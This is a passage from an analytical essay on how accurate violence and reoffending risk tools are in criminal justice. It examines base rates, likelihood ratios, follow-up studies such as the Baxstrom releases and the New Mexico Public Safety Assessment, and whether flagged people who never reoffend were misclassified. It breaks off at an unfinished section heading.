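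Pollanen notes that the number needed to treat ranges from 3 to 100 for effective medical treatments. That range is an awkward standard for judging 8.5, which might sound good against it, because patients take a drug for a chance of benefiting themselves, while detained people lose their freedom for someone else's safety.

The simple formula assumes that detention prevents the act completely. This requires the person to stay in custody for the whole period the prediction covers, commit no violence against staff or other prisoners, and not merely delay the crime until release. If detention prevented only half of the predicted acts, the number at a 3% base rate would double from 8.5 to 17. It would rise further if time in jail made people more likely to offend afterwards, a possibility von Hirsch also raised. The true number could also be lower than 8.5, because some people would commit several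 violent offences and some offences never reach the records.

The number needed to detain is also based on comparing detention with release without conditions. If supervision or a GPS tag would have stopped some of the offences, detention prevents fewer additional ones, so more people must be detained to prevent each additional offence.

When more people are flagged, the average number needed to detain can understate how few of the added people would offend. On ProPublica's figures, at a 3% base rate, counting medium COMPAS scores as flags would add roughly 186 people per 1,000 to the 101 already flagged, and only about 4 of the 186 would offend. The average number needed to detain would rise from 8.5 to about 18, but for the added group alone it would be more than 40.

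### Predicting homicide

Homicide is the extreme case because it is so rare, with about 600 a year in England and Wales. In April 2025 Statewatch, a British civil liberties charity, published documents about a government "Homicide Prediction Project" and accused the Ministry of Justice of secretly building a system to predict who would commit murder. The ministry had said in its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a letter answering a request about the project, that the work was for research only and would not affect how the justice system treated any individual. Statewatch noted that other project documents mentioned "future operationalisation".

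The Ministry of Justice's *Target variable definition* lists 58 offences that the project counted as "homicide", including wounding, arson that endangers life and possessing a gun with intent to endanger life. The ministry's analysts published the results as a study of "serious violence". *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) followed 274,811 people who had at least one conviction and a completed risk assessment. The follow-up lasted nine years, to capture as many serious offences as possible. Even with this broad definition, long follow-up and previously convicted group, only 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women had a new conviction for serious violence.

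The analysts started with more than 1,500 variables from probation, prison and police records and compared three kinds of model, two of them modern machine-learning methods. They preferred a model that used 40 variables. When it flagged a man, it was right 20% of the time in the data used to build it and 18% of the time in data held back for testing. For women, the figures were 8.9% and 4.5%, though the 4.5% came from a small sample.

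Those results imply a likelihood ratio of about 5 for men and between 2 and 5 for women. They support Pollanen's range better than most of the evidence he cites, because they come from a far larger group, another country and much richer data. The choice of method made little difference. On the analysts' main measure of accuracy, which unlike AUC depends on the base rate, the preferred model scored 0.139 for men and an older method, logistic regression, scored 0.137, while random guessing would have scored 0.045. The main limit seems to be a lack of information about who will become violent, which a better algorithm can't supply.

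The threshold was already fairly strict. Published figures imply that, in the data used to build the model, it flagged about 4% of men, including roughly one in six of those who went on to commit serious violence. An assault on prison staff by a man under 25 was among the most precise warning signs. Such men were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later, but more than 80% of them still had no conviction for it in nine years.

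Setchi and colleagues state that nobody can predict these offences with high certainty, and that a tool can only show whether one person's risk is higher or lower than another's. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* is more critical, reporting much agreement in the research on psychiatric patients that tools claiming to predict homicide are unhelpful.

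A flag for murder alone would be wrong far more often. By September 2024, courts had convicted 60 people of murders that the Probation Service had recorded for 2022/23 as serious further offences by people on probation. As a rough illustration, suppose that 60 murders a year came from a group the size of the one in the ministry's study, or about one murder for every 4,600 people. A flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 4,600 for half the people it picked out to commit murder. With a ratio of 5 and a sensitivity of 40%, it would pick out about 22,000 people, of whom 24 would commit murder within the year, so the state would have to hold about 900 people for a year to prevent one murder.

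## What follow-up studies found about people rated high risk

The most direct way to check a prediction that someone is dangerous is to release the person and see what happens. Governments rarely choose to do this, but court rulings forced New York to do it twice.

### People released by court order

Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence ended in 1961, but New York kept him in Dannemora State Hospital, which held prisoners the state had declared mentally ill. In February 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that this denied him equal protection of the law. Because of the ruling, the state moved nearly 1,000 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals.

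Researchers at the state's Department of Mental Hygiene followed a sample of these patients, 98 of whom later went free. Police rearrested 20 of them. Courts convicted 11 people on 18 counts, but half of the counts were for public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy. In a 1974 reanalysis, the researchers therefore counted only violence against people, such as assault, robbery or rape, including cases where the patient was sent back to hospital instead of to jail. By that measure, 14 of the 98 (14%) were violent.

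The researchers then looked for facts that would have identified the 14. Age and criminal record worked best. Of the 36 patients who were under 50 and had a fairly serious record, 11 (31%) were violent, compared with 3 of the other 62 (5%). That gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6, within the range Pollanen estimates for modern tools. This ratio probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing who had been arrested. Even so, the rule produced 28 mistakes (25 false positives and 3 missed patients), while predicting that nobody would be violent would have produced only 14.

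The Baxstrom patients show that New York was confining many people who could live outside without hurting anyone. But they are a poor guide to how a newly arrested man of 25 would behave, because they were middle-aged, had spent an average of 14 years in the secure hospitals, and went free only after staff at the ordinary hospitals agreed.

The other ruling came in the early 1980s, when federal courts struck down a New York law that let judges hold juveniles before trial to prevent new crimes. Some juveniles whom judges had ordered held as dangerous went free before the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1984. In a 1996 article, Jeffrey Fagan and Martin Guggenheim compared them with similar juveniles whom judges had not ordered held. Most of those judged dangerous had no new arrest before their cases ended, although a larger share of them had one than in the comparison group.

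In his 1981 book, John Monahan estimated from research of this kind that at most one in three of clinicians' predictions of violence were correct. His estimate applied to mentally ill people in institutions who had already been violent and were followed for several years. Violence is fairly common in that group, so the same clinicians would probably be right less often about people in general.

Clinicians have sometimes predicted violence more accurately. Over four years in California, treatment staff sought to extend the commitment of 31 patients they considered dangerous. In the next one to five years, 61% had a documented assault, compared with 26% of 31 matched patients whose commitment was not extended. The samples were small, and the researchers used hospital files as well as criminal records, so the rates would include assaults that never led to an arrest.

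### Fazel's review of 73 samples

The most widely cited figures on risk tools come from Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*. They combined follow-up studies of nine common tools, covering 73 samples from 13 countries. The number of people is 24,827 in the paper's full title and 24,847 in its text. About 24% of them offended over an average of just over four years. The reviewers counted violence and other antisocial acts in clinical records as offences, even without a conviction.

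In the median sample, 41% of the people whom violence tools rated as moderate or high risk went on to be violent. The median was 23% for tools that predict sexual offences and 52% for tools that predict crime of any kind. Results varied widely across samples. For violence, the middle half of samples ranged from 27% to 60%.

The violence tools did better than chance, even though fewer than half of the people they flagged (41%) went on to commit violence. Flagging people at random would have been right only as often as violence occurred in the group, which was 32% in the typical sample. The tools for sexual offences and for any crime also beat chance. The former were right about 23% of the people they flagged, against a base rate of 17%, and the latter about 52%, against 28%.

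The violence tools' margin over chance is still small, largely because the reviewers counted "moderate" ratings as flags. This threshold caught 92% of the people who became violent but also flagged 64% of those who did not. At a base rate of 32%, that means flagging nearly three-quarters of everyone assessed. Even a tool that missed no violent person could be right only about 44% of the time if it flagged that many people. When the reviewers left out people rated moderate and compared only the high and low groups, the false-positive rate fell from 64% to 28%.

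Low ratings were more informative than high ones. Only 9% of the people whom violence tools rated low risk became violent, less than a third of the base rate. Fazel and colleagues calculated the "number safely discharged" and found that a hospital could release about ten such people before one of them committed a violent act. They concluded that the tools could help to screen out low-risk people but should not decide detention, sentencing or release on their own. That follows from their figures, but the screening would help only about a quarter of the people assessed, because the tools flagged the rest.

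The reviewers also put the number needed to detain for violence at two, compared with six in a 2001 review of earlier studies. A number of six means that flags were right about 17% of the time, which is less than the 26% base rate in the studies the 2001 review covered, so it was presumably calculated with a lower base rate. The drop from six to two may therefore not reflect a large improvement in prediction.

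Missing data could have made the tools look slightly better than they are. Fazel and colleagues asked other researchers for the four raw counts for 330 samples and received them for 62. Among the missing samples whose accuracy they could estimate, it was slightly lower than in the samples they obtained.

### Scales for sexual offences

American courts deciding whether to commit sex offenders after prison often hear evidence based on scales such as the Static-99, which scores ten facts about a man and his record. The Static-99 was used in 13 of the 20 sexual-offence samples in Fazel's review. Although those 20 samples had the longest follow-up in the review, nearly seven years on average, only 23% of flagged people had a new sexual offence, compared with 7% of the others.

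The 23% reoffending rate covers more than the men with the highest scores, because the reviewers also counted people in the Static-99's "moderate-low" category as flagged. Across all the sexual-offence scales, 88% of the people who reoffended had been flagged, but so had 66% of those who didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. An evaluator who recommends commitment only for men in the top category uses a much stricter threshold, and a larger share of those men would probably reoffend.

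A more recent review does little to fill this gap. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, found three sufficiently large, independent tests of how well the Static-99 predicts sexual offences by former patients of secure hospitals. Their combined AUC was 0.66. The review excluded sex offenders referred for civil commitment, for whom an error matters most.

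### Patients leaving secure hospitals

The 2023 review was mainly about violence by patients after they leave forensic hospitals, which treat people who have offended or who pose a serious risk to others. Ogonah and colleagues found 50 studies of 36 tools, with 10,460 patients in 12 countries. The combined AUCs for violence ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the tool. Fazel's review 11 years earlier had a median AUC of 0.72 for violence tools across a wider range of settings, so there is little sign that prediction had improved.

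Only nine of the 50 studies reported how often flags for violence were right, and the figures ranged from 30% to 74%. Among those nine, the highest sensitivity was 80% and the lowest false-positive rate was 15%. Even with both, which give a likelihood ratio of 5.3, a tool's flags would be right 74% of the time only if at least 35% of patients became violent. Ogonah and colleagues put the usual rate of reconviction for violence at about 12% within two years of discharge. At that base rate, the same hypothetical tool's flags would be right about 42% of the time.

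For tools that predict reoffending of any kind, the review also gives a range of 0% to 28% for the share of flagged people who reoffended. The 0% looks like a mistake, because every tool in that comparison flagged at least 60% of the people who reoffended, so some of its flags must have been correct.

Most of this research is weak. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, and only one reported how well its tool was calibrated. Many samples had fewer than 100 patients. The reviewers admit that their rating method, which comes from general medicine, may be too strict for studies of crime. They still advise hospitals not to base decisions about length of stay on a tool unless tests have shown it has high sensitivity.

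### The Public Safety Assessment's violence flag

Violence is much rarer among defendants awaiting trial than in most of the samples in these reviews. In 2019, Barabas, Benjamin and other academics sent an Illinois court commission *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, a statement opposing pretrial tools. It reported that 92% of people with the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag had no arrest for a violent crime. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, gives a similar figure of 89% to 91%.

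The 92%, which also appears in the Center for Effective Public Policy's training slides, comes from the data used to build the tool. Tests elsewhere have produced broadly similar figures. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) examined 22,387 felony cases in the New Mexico county and found new violence in 8.7% of the flagged cases and 4.0% of the rest. About 91% of flagged cases therefore had no new violence on record.

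The newest large test covers 10,872 felony cases from two other New Mexico court districts. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) found no new violence in 87.3% of the 1,388 flagged cases and 95.3% of the others. The 12.7% rate of new violence in flagged cases may be too low. The researchers meant to exclude defendants who stayed in custody, but their table lists only 83% of the cases as released before trial. If the other defendants were in jail throughout, the rate of new violence among flagged defendants who were free would be about 15%, or higher if judges held flagged defendants more often than others.

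Chicago's figures are the most extreme. In The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, the director of a Chicago bail fund said that 1% of flagged people and 0.5% of unflagged people were rearrested for violence. She opposed the tool, and the article does not give the counts behind her figures.

The nine-in-ten statement is therefore accurate. In Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, defenders of risk tools accused the academics of misstating the tools' strengths and weaknesses, and some of the academics' conclusions do go too far. The academics wrote that no tool can adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's, but in every place with figures, flagged defendants were at least twice as likely as the others to have a new violent arrest or charge.

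Three of the signatories, Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, repeated the 92% figure in a New York Times article, *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (2019). They argue that a tool "calibrated to be as accurate as possible" would predict that nobody will be violent. This confuses calibration with making the fewest mistakes. Predicting no violence would produce the fewest mistakes, as it did with the Baxstrom patients, but a calibrated tool would show the judge that about 8% of people like this defendant are arrested for violence, compared with 2% of other defendants. That would answer their better complaint, that judges see a flag with no indication of how likely violence is.

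The New Mexico results are also worse than Pollanen's projection. He projects that a flag as strong as COMPAS's would be right 18% of the time at a base rate of 5%. In New Mexico the base rates were 4.8% and 5.7%, but the flag was right only 8.7% and 12.7% of the time, because its likelihood ratios were about 1.9 and 2.4. Severson and colleagues rate the violence flag's performance as poor. They recommend that New Mexico keep the tool, which did better at predicting missed court dates and crime in general, but give judges more information about how uncertain its violence predictions are.

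### The results side by side

The table gives the share of flagged and unflagged people who were recorded as committing the predicted act. The row for men on probation comes from the Ministry of Justice's 2025 study of serious violence in England and Wales.

| Group | Predicted act | Follow-up | Base rate | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxstrom patients released | Violence | Up to about 4 years | 14% | 31% | 5% |
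| Fazel and colleagues, violence tools | Violence | 3.3 years | 32% | 41% | 9% |
| Same review, sexual-offence tools | Sexual offence | 6.9 years | 17% | 23% | 7% |
| Same review, general tools | Any offence | 2.8 years | 28% | 52% | 24% |
| Ogonah and colleagues, nine studies | Violence | Varies | Varies | 30–74% | 4–30% |
| Men known to probation | Serious violence | 9 years | 4.5% | 18% | About 4% |
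| Public Safety Assessment, original data | Violent arrest | Before trial | Not given | 8% | 2% |
| Same tool, Bernalillo County | New violence | Before trial | 4.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Same tool, two New Mexico districts | New violence | About 4 months | 5.7% | 12.7% | 4.7% |

Follow-up times for Fazel's review and the two New Mexico districts are averages.

### Why the figures differ

In the table, flags for violence were right 41% of the time for the tools in Fazel's review and about 10% of the time for the Public Safety Assessment. Most of that gap comes from the difference in base rates, so it doesn't show that the tools in Fazel's review are far better. If violence had been as common in the two New Mexico districts as in Fazel's typical sample, the Public Safety Assessment's flag would have been right about 53% of the time. At New Mexico's base rate, the flag in Fazel's review would have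 been right about 8% of the time.

This doesn't make the Public Safety Assessment the better tool, because a stricter threshold usually gives a higher likelihood ratio. It flagged only 13% of the New Mexico cases, while the violence tools in the review flagged nearly three-quarters of the people assessed. Across all thresholds, the tools in the review were better at separating violent people from others, with a median AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.58 for the New Mexico flag. This comparison slightly disadvantages the flag, because a yes-or-no label has only one threshold and loses information that a full scale keeps.

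How often a high risk flag is right depends just as much on how broadly the predicted act is defined. The Public Safety Assessment rates the risk of any new crime and the risk of missing court on separate scales from 1 to 6. In the two New Mexico districts, 40% of people with the top score for new crime had a new arrest or charge, and 52% of those with the top score for missing court failed to appear. The tool's flags are therefore right about half the time or about an eighth of the time, depending on what they predict. Among the Baxstrom patients, police rearrested 47% of the younger group with serious records, but only 31% of that group were violent.

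A longer follow-up also gives people more time to offend. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, a study of a tool called FoVOx, cites rates of 3 to 4.5 violent offences a year for every 100 former forensic patients. The extra time does not seem to affect how well the tools distinguish people who reoffend from those who don't. Neither Fazel's review nor Ogonah's found a link between length of follow-up and accuracy on measures that don't depend on the base rate.

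Adjusting for follow-up time can reverse the order of two results. The rate for flagged New Mexico defendants was 12.7% over about four months, or roughly 3% a month. The rate for people flagged for violence in Fazel's review was 41% over about 39 months, or roughly 1% a month. This comparison is crude, partly because offending tends to be most frequent soon after release, but it shows that comparing the two percentages without the follow-up times can be misleading.

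The setting determines who is assessed and what happens to them afterwards. Most people in secure hospitals and prisons have already done something serious, while courts assess nearly everyone who is arrested. After release, some people are supervised, return to hospital or go to jail for something else, which gives them fewer opportunities to offend. In New Mexico, judges ordered supervision in 39% of the cases. Two separate questions are whether a flagged person who stayed out of trouble under supervision was wrongly flagged, and how much violence never reaches the records.

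Pretrial figures also leave out the people judges detain. Washington, D.C., offers a partial check on how much this lowers the measured rate of violence, because it releases 94% of people accused of a crime. According to Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, only 2% of those released are arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. Even if all of the remaining 6% would have been arrested for violence, the overall rate would be only about 8%. So, at least in Washington, counting the people detained could not bring the rate near the 32% in Fazel's samples.

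The last difference is how long people have already been free when someone reads their score. Suppose that 40 of 100 flagged people will offend within five years: 18 in the first year, 10 in the second, and 12 in the remaining three. After two years, 72 people have not offended, and 12 of them will offend in the next three. Their chance of offending in that time is about 17%, compared with 40% over the full five years when they were released. The chance can fall without anyone changing, because the people most likely to offend have mostly done so already and left the group.

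Many items on a risk tool, such as age at first arrest, can never improve, so an old score won't reflect the fall in risk as a person spends more time free without offending. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* measured the effect in a large group of people serving sentences outside prison. Models that ignored time spent free without offending became steadily less accurate, and the researchers advise against using such models without recalibrating them. Their own tool, OxMore, takes that time into account, so a supervising officer can re-estimate a person's risk during the sentence.

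## Whether a flagged person who is not rearrested was wrongly classified

In two New Mexico court districts, about 87 of every 100 cases with the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag ended with no new violence on record. Many writers treat such flags as mistakes. Van Ginneken (2019), in *The Use of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, describes false positives as "inaccurately labelled as high risk". Douglas, Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry*, count both false positives and people rated low risk who do offend as "prediction errors". They warn that courts and hospitals may be detaining false positives unnecessarily.

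There are three reasons to doubt that a flagged person who is not rearrested was wrongly classified. The record may have missed a crime. Detention, supervision or treatment may have prevented one. And a 30% chance of violence implies a 70% chance of none, so the estimate isn't refuted when the person stays peaceful.

### Undetected crime and mistaken arrests

Records miss a great deal of crime, especially sexual crime. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, estimates from victim surveys that only about 10% of sex crimes reach the police. This doesn't mean that ten times as many men reoffend as the records show, because a man who keeps offending has many chances to be caught. If each offence had a 10% chance of being detected, a man who committed five would have a 41% chance of being caught at least once, and a man who committed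 ten would have a 65% chance. Men with a conviction may also be easier to catch than men unknown to the police.

Nobody knows how large the gap is between recorded and actual reoffending. In 2019 Nicholas Scurich and Richard John estimated that a recorded rate of 15% over five years could mean a true rate anywhere from 19% to 82%, depending on the assumptions. Helmus thinks the gap is probably smaller than they feared, because their models assumed that known offenders are no more likely to be caught than unknown ones, that men keep offending at the same rate as they age, and that every allegation is true. But Helmus concedes that there isn't enough evidence to give better numbers.

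Undetected crime matters more for some flags than for others. If only half of those who were violent were arrested for it, the true rates in the Public Safety Assessment's original data would be 16% rather than 8% for people with the violence flag, and 4% rather than 2% for the rest. Flagged people would still be four times as likely as the others to be violent, and 84 in 100 of them would still not have been violent. For half of the flagged people to have been violent, 84% of the violent ones would have to have escaped arrest. On the sexual-offence scales in Fazel's review, 23% of flagged people had a new sexual offence on record. Most of them would have reoffended if the records missed just over half of reoffenders, which is quite possible.

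Miller and Morris (1987), in *Predictions of Dangerousness*, reject "any assumptions made about unreported crime to boost reliance upon predictions", although such assumptions would help their case. They are American lawyers who defend a limited use of predictions in sentencing. They accept that studies may understate violence, but note that less violence than property crime goes unreported and that researchers who follow a group closely may learn of acts the police miss. They think the recorded rate must be high enough to justify a decision without counting hidden crime.

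They give no argument for this rule, but there is a good one. An estimate of hidden crime applies to a whole group and can't show which of its members offended. A man with no new arrest can't rebut the suggestion that he committed an undetected crime. An official who wanted to detain him could also choose whichever assumption gave a high enough estimate, and estimates for sexual offences vary widely.

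The record can also make a wrong flag look correct. Police arrest some innocent people, and a study that counts arrests will treat those the tool flagged as correct predictions. Van Ginneken points out that arrests and parole violations partly reflect how police and probation officers work. An officer who visits a flagged person every week will notice things that would go unnoticed without those visits.

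Counting only returns to prison creates a different problem, according to Singh and Castillo's (2026) study of prisoners in Catalonia, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. Courts there can be so slow that someone serves one sentence, goes home, and then returns to prison for a crime committed before that sentence began. A simple count would wrongly record this as reoffending. To avoid this, Singh and Castillo turned the legal definition of reoffending into rules for a computer and revised them until the results matched the judgements of researchers at the Catalan justice department.

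### People whom detention or supervision may have stopped

A risk estimate is most useful to a judge when it predicts what a defendant would do if released without restrictions. But the judge may respond to a high estimate by ordering supervision. If the defendant then hurts nobody, his record doesn't show whether the supervision stopped him or he would have hurt nobody anyway.

Supervision probably explains only a minority of false positives for violence. Even if supervision had prevented half the violence that flagged defendants in the two New Mexico districts would have committed, only about 25% of those defendants would have been violent without it. Half is a generous assumption, because judges ordered supervision in only 39% of cases.

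Detention is a harder problem because no one can observe whether a detained person would have offended if released. In Yolo County, 40 of the 729 released defendants had a new offence on record, and another 893 defendants stayed in jail. The base rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of the 893 would have offended, to 58%, if all of them would have. The Yolo records can't narrow that range, so researchers have to make an assumption about the detained defendants or compare them with people who were released.

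Differences between judges offer one such comparison. Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a strict judge and a lenient one see similar defendants over time. In an invented example, each of them sees 1,000 defendants:

| | Released | Violent arrests | Rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict judge** | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| **Lenient judge** | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| **Difference** | 200 | 14 | 7% |

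The lenient judge releases 200 more people, and there are 14 more arrests for violence. This suggests that about 7% of the defendants whom only the strict judge would jail would be arrested for violence if released. A researcher could test a flag by making the same comparison among flagged defendants alone.

The method works only if assignment is close to random, the two judges broadly agree about who is most dangerous, and they order similar supervision for the people they release. It also provides no information about the 200 defendants whom even the lenient judge detains, who may be the most dangerous of all. The estimate by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, which Pollanen uses to argue that missing outcomes can't vindicate the tools, comes from this kind of comparison, so it also leaves out defendants whom even lenient judges detain.

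Pollanen also replies that a judge needs to know how often people are violent when released, and that rearrest rates among released people measure this. This argument works only if the defendant resembles the people judges released earlier. He accepts that released people are probably safer than detained ones, but says this makes his analysis "more conservative". That seems backwards, because a higher true base rate would mean his figures exaggerate how far the tools fall short.

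His other reply poses a dilemma for defenders of the tools. If detained defendants are far more dangerous than released ones, judges are already finding the dangerous people without a tool. If the tool performs poorly on released defendants, the only ones on whom researchers can check it, there is no reason to trust it on detained ones. But judges may have used the tool's scores to decide whom to detain, and the selective detention that Greiner and colleagues described can make a tool look worse than it is.

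Missing outcomes would have to raise a 3% base rate about sixfold before half of the flags from a tool like COMPAS were correct, and this calculation is a better answer than either reply. Missing outcomes are also less of a problem in the court-ordered Baxstrom releases, where most patients were not violent even in the group with the highest rate of violence.

### Dangerousness as a present condition

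Even with perfect records and no intervention, it would be unclear whether a flagged person who committed no violence was misjudged. If a tool gives a man a 30% chance of violence and he hurts nobody, the estimate may still have been right. Testing such estimates requires the outcomes of many people. If just 10 of 100 people with that estimate were violent, the tool was almost certainly poorly calibrated, but this wouldn't show which of the other 90 it had misjudged.

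Miller and Morris argue that a prediction of dangerousness describes a person's present condition, which is membership of a group with a known rate of violence, rather than a future result. They compare it to the unexploded bombs found in London after the Second World War. Crews had to move each bomb and make it safe, but deaths and severe injuries were very rare, so there were many "false positives" for every bomb that went off. Yet nobody would say of a bomb that "because it proved to be a 'false positive' it was not dangerous". They conclude that calling a person dangerous can likewise be correct even if he never hurts anyone and the prediction of violence proves wrong.

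Miller and Morris write that if a one-in-three rate meant that one person was guilty and the other two were innocent, nobody could justify detaining all three. Even a rate of nine in ten wouldn't justify detaining all ten, because one of them would still be innocent. They follow the British writers Jean Floud and Warren Young, who accused critics of confusing statistical errors with particular people whom the state had misjudged.

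The comparison assumes, as Miller and Morris openly state, that all or nearly all of the bombs could have exploded. An engineer can check this by inspecting a bomb's fuse and explosive. A risk tool uses facts such as a person's age, past arrests and employment, which don't directly show whether that person could become violent. Miller and Morris concede that "some eternally docile individual with bad luck" could meet every requirement for a high-risk group. They believe that people in such groups differ little in how prone they are to violence, but they offer no evidence for this.

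Their argument uses "condition" in two senses. The first is membership in the high-scoring group, which includes everyone with a high score unless somebody added up the points wrongly. The second is a disposition to violence, like a live bomb's disposition to explode, which not everyone in the group need have. The bomb example is persuasive because a live bomb contains explosive, but follow-up studies establish only the group's rate. A docile man with a high score is more like an empty bomb casing. A crew that can't tell the casing from a live bomb is right to clear the street, but they wouldn't go on calling it dangerous after opening it and finding nothing inside.

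Treating dangerousness as a condition also doesn't answer the complaint about unnecessary detention. Van Ginneken notes that modern tools estimate a chance and don't sort people into future offenders and everyone else, but that decisions based on the estimates have the same consequences as if the tools did sort people that way. A man with an estimated 30% chance of violence is either detained or not. If he would have hurt nobody, detaining him prevented no violence, even if the estimate was accurate. In that sense Douglas and colleagues are right that some false positives lose their freedom unnecessarily, and Miller and Morris are right that this doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

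### Chance and ignorance

Miller and Morris concede that their argument would fail if each person's future were already fixed. In that case, people who turned out to be harmless would never have been dangerous. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, takes almost this view. She argues that of 100 people with a 75% risk of reoffending, 75 will certainly reoffend and 25 certainly won't. On her account, strictly speaking, no individual in the group has a 75% risk, and the figure only reflects that nobody can tell them apart. She quotes Bernard Robertson and G. A. Vignaux, who call probability "a measure of our own uncertainty".

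Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, describe a different possibility, in which each person has a resistance to violence that rises and falls from day to day. Provocations such as insults, threats or episodes of illness arrive partly by chance. Someone becomes violent when a provocation is stronger than his resistance at that moment. Whether this happens within five years may depend on how drunk he was one evening or whether a weapon was nearby. Small changes in circumstances might therefore have reversed a man's outcome, whether he was violent or not.

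Follow-up studies can't settle the disagreement. If each of 100 people has a 75% chance of reoffending, about 75 will reoffend. The result would look the same if 75 were certain to reoffend and 25 were certain not to. Researchers could distinguish the two cases only by letting the same people live through the same years many times. The truth could also lie in between, with some people at 95% and others at 20%.

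If Meyerson is right, the 25 people were never going to offend, so it is natural to call them misjudged. The 75% estimate was still correct for someone who knew only which group they belonged to. She goes too far when she calls any prediction about one person from group statistics "unfounded". If 75% of one group and 5% of another will reoffend, a parole board with no other information has good reason to worry more about a member of the first group, even if every individual's future is fixed.

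### Choosing the reference class

The group whose record supplies a person's estimated chance is his reference class. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, so the estimate depends on which group the evaluator chooses. Helmus reports several rates that an evaluator might use for a man convicted of a sexual offence:

| Comparison group | Follow-up | New sexual offence on record |
|---|---|---|
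| Men in 61 early studies | 4 to 5 years | 13% |
| Men in 12 more representative samples | 5 years | 7% |
| Men convicted in Texas | 5 years | 4% |
| Men with the lowest Static-99R scores | 5 years | 1% |
| Men with the highest Static-99R scores | 5 years | 53% |

The Static-99R is a revised version of the Static-99. The early studies overrepresent high-risk men, partly because prisons and intensive treatment programmes keep the most detailed files. An evaluator who used the 13% for a typical man in Texas would overstate his risk about threefold. Such an error matters especially in civil commitment, where some American states require a court to find that a man is more likely than not to reoffend. In the table, only men with the highest scores have a recorded reoffending rate above 50%.

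The narrowest group that fits a person may contain too few people to give a precise reoffending rate, and adding more facts about him eventually leaves him as its only member. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a 12-item scale, sorts violent offenders into nine categories. All nine people in the top category of the original sample were violent again, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the category's true rate runs from 70% to 100%.

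The reoffending rate for a narrowly defined group may not hold elsewhere. Helmus found that men with the same Static-99R score reoffended at noticeably different rates in different samples, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. One likely explanation is that the samples differed in things the scale leaves out, especially risk factors that change over time.

New information can change a person's estimated risk even when the person has not changed. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a study that scanned the brains of released offenders during a test of self-control. Over four years, police rearrested 52% of those with low activity in one brain region and 31% of those with high activity. Learning that an offender had low activity would raise his estimated risk, although the scan would not have changed him.

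Dawid concludes that an individual's risk is always relative to the information used. Given a fixed set of information, each person seems to have essentially one right risk figure, though usually nobody can calculate it. With different information, a different figure can be equally right. He considers the idea of individual risk deeply problematic philosophically but still useful in practice.

This suggests a better test of misclassification than whether someone is rearrested. An evaluator misclassifies a man by ignoring an available fact that would have placed him in a group with a very different reoffending rate. For example, Helmus reports that most men convicted of sexual offences who have been free for 10 to 15 years without committing another sexual offence are no more likely to commit one than other people with a criminal record. Giving such a man the rate for newly released men would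 be a mistake whether or not he later reoffended.

### The dispute over individual margins of error

In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that statistical tools are too uncertain about any one person to be useful, with errors for individuals "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless". They used the original results for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, from 608 violent offenders, about 32% of whom were violent again. In the largest of the guide's nine risk categories, which had 116 people, the rate was 35%. The 95% confidence interval for that category's true rate was 27% to 44%, but the interval they gave for an individual in the category was 3% to 91%.

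Their argument spread widely in forensic psychology and law. Van Ginneken cites it to support the view that applying group data to individuals is "empirically flawed". Imrey and Dawid examined the statistics and found them "seriously mistaken in many particulars". They argue that these calculations should play no part in the debate over whether courts should use risk tools, but take no position on that question themselves.

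The wide interval comes from entering a sample size of one into a formula for the uncertainty of a group's rate. For a rate of 35%, the formula gives 27% to 44% with 116 people and 3% to 91% with one person. But a sample of one person can't have a rate of 35%, because that person either was violent or was not. The same method would put the chance of heads on a single toss of a fair coin between 5% and 95%, even though that chance is 50% and only the result of the toss is uncertain.

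The calculation blurs a distinction that Imrey and Dawid explain. A confidence interval puts limits on an unknown fixed quantity, such as the true rate of violence among everyone with a certain score, while a prediction interval puts limits on an observation that nobody has made yet. One person can only be observed to be violent or not violent. When the chance of violence is about 35%, neither outcome is unlikely enough to rule out, so a prediction interval would include both and add nothing to the estimate a judge has already heard.

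Hart, Michie and Cooke were right that a precise group rate can leave much unknown about an individual. Imrey and Dawid define a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, and measuring that average more precisely doesn't show how widely those risks differ. If researchers had followed a million people in the category, the interval around 35% would be very narrow, but some members might still have a risk of 5% and others 80%. An expert could tell a court that about 35 in 100 men with this score were violent again and that the true rate for such men is probably between 27% and 44%, but couldn't say how far this man's own risk was from the average.

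Evaluators can also put someone in the wrong category, as Cooke and Michie argued in later work, and this is misclassification in the plainest sense. If a probation officer gives a man a point for someone else's warrant and that point gets him rated high risk, the rating is wrong even if he is arrested the next day.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

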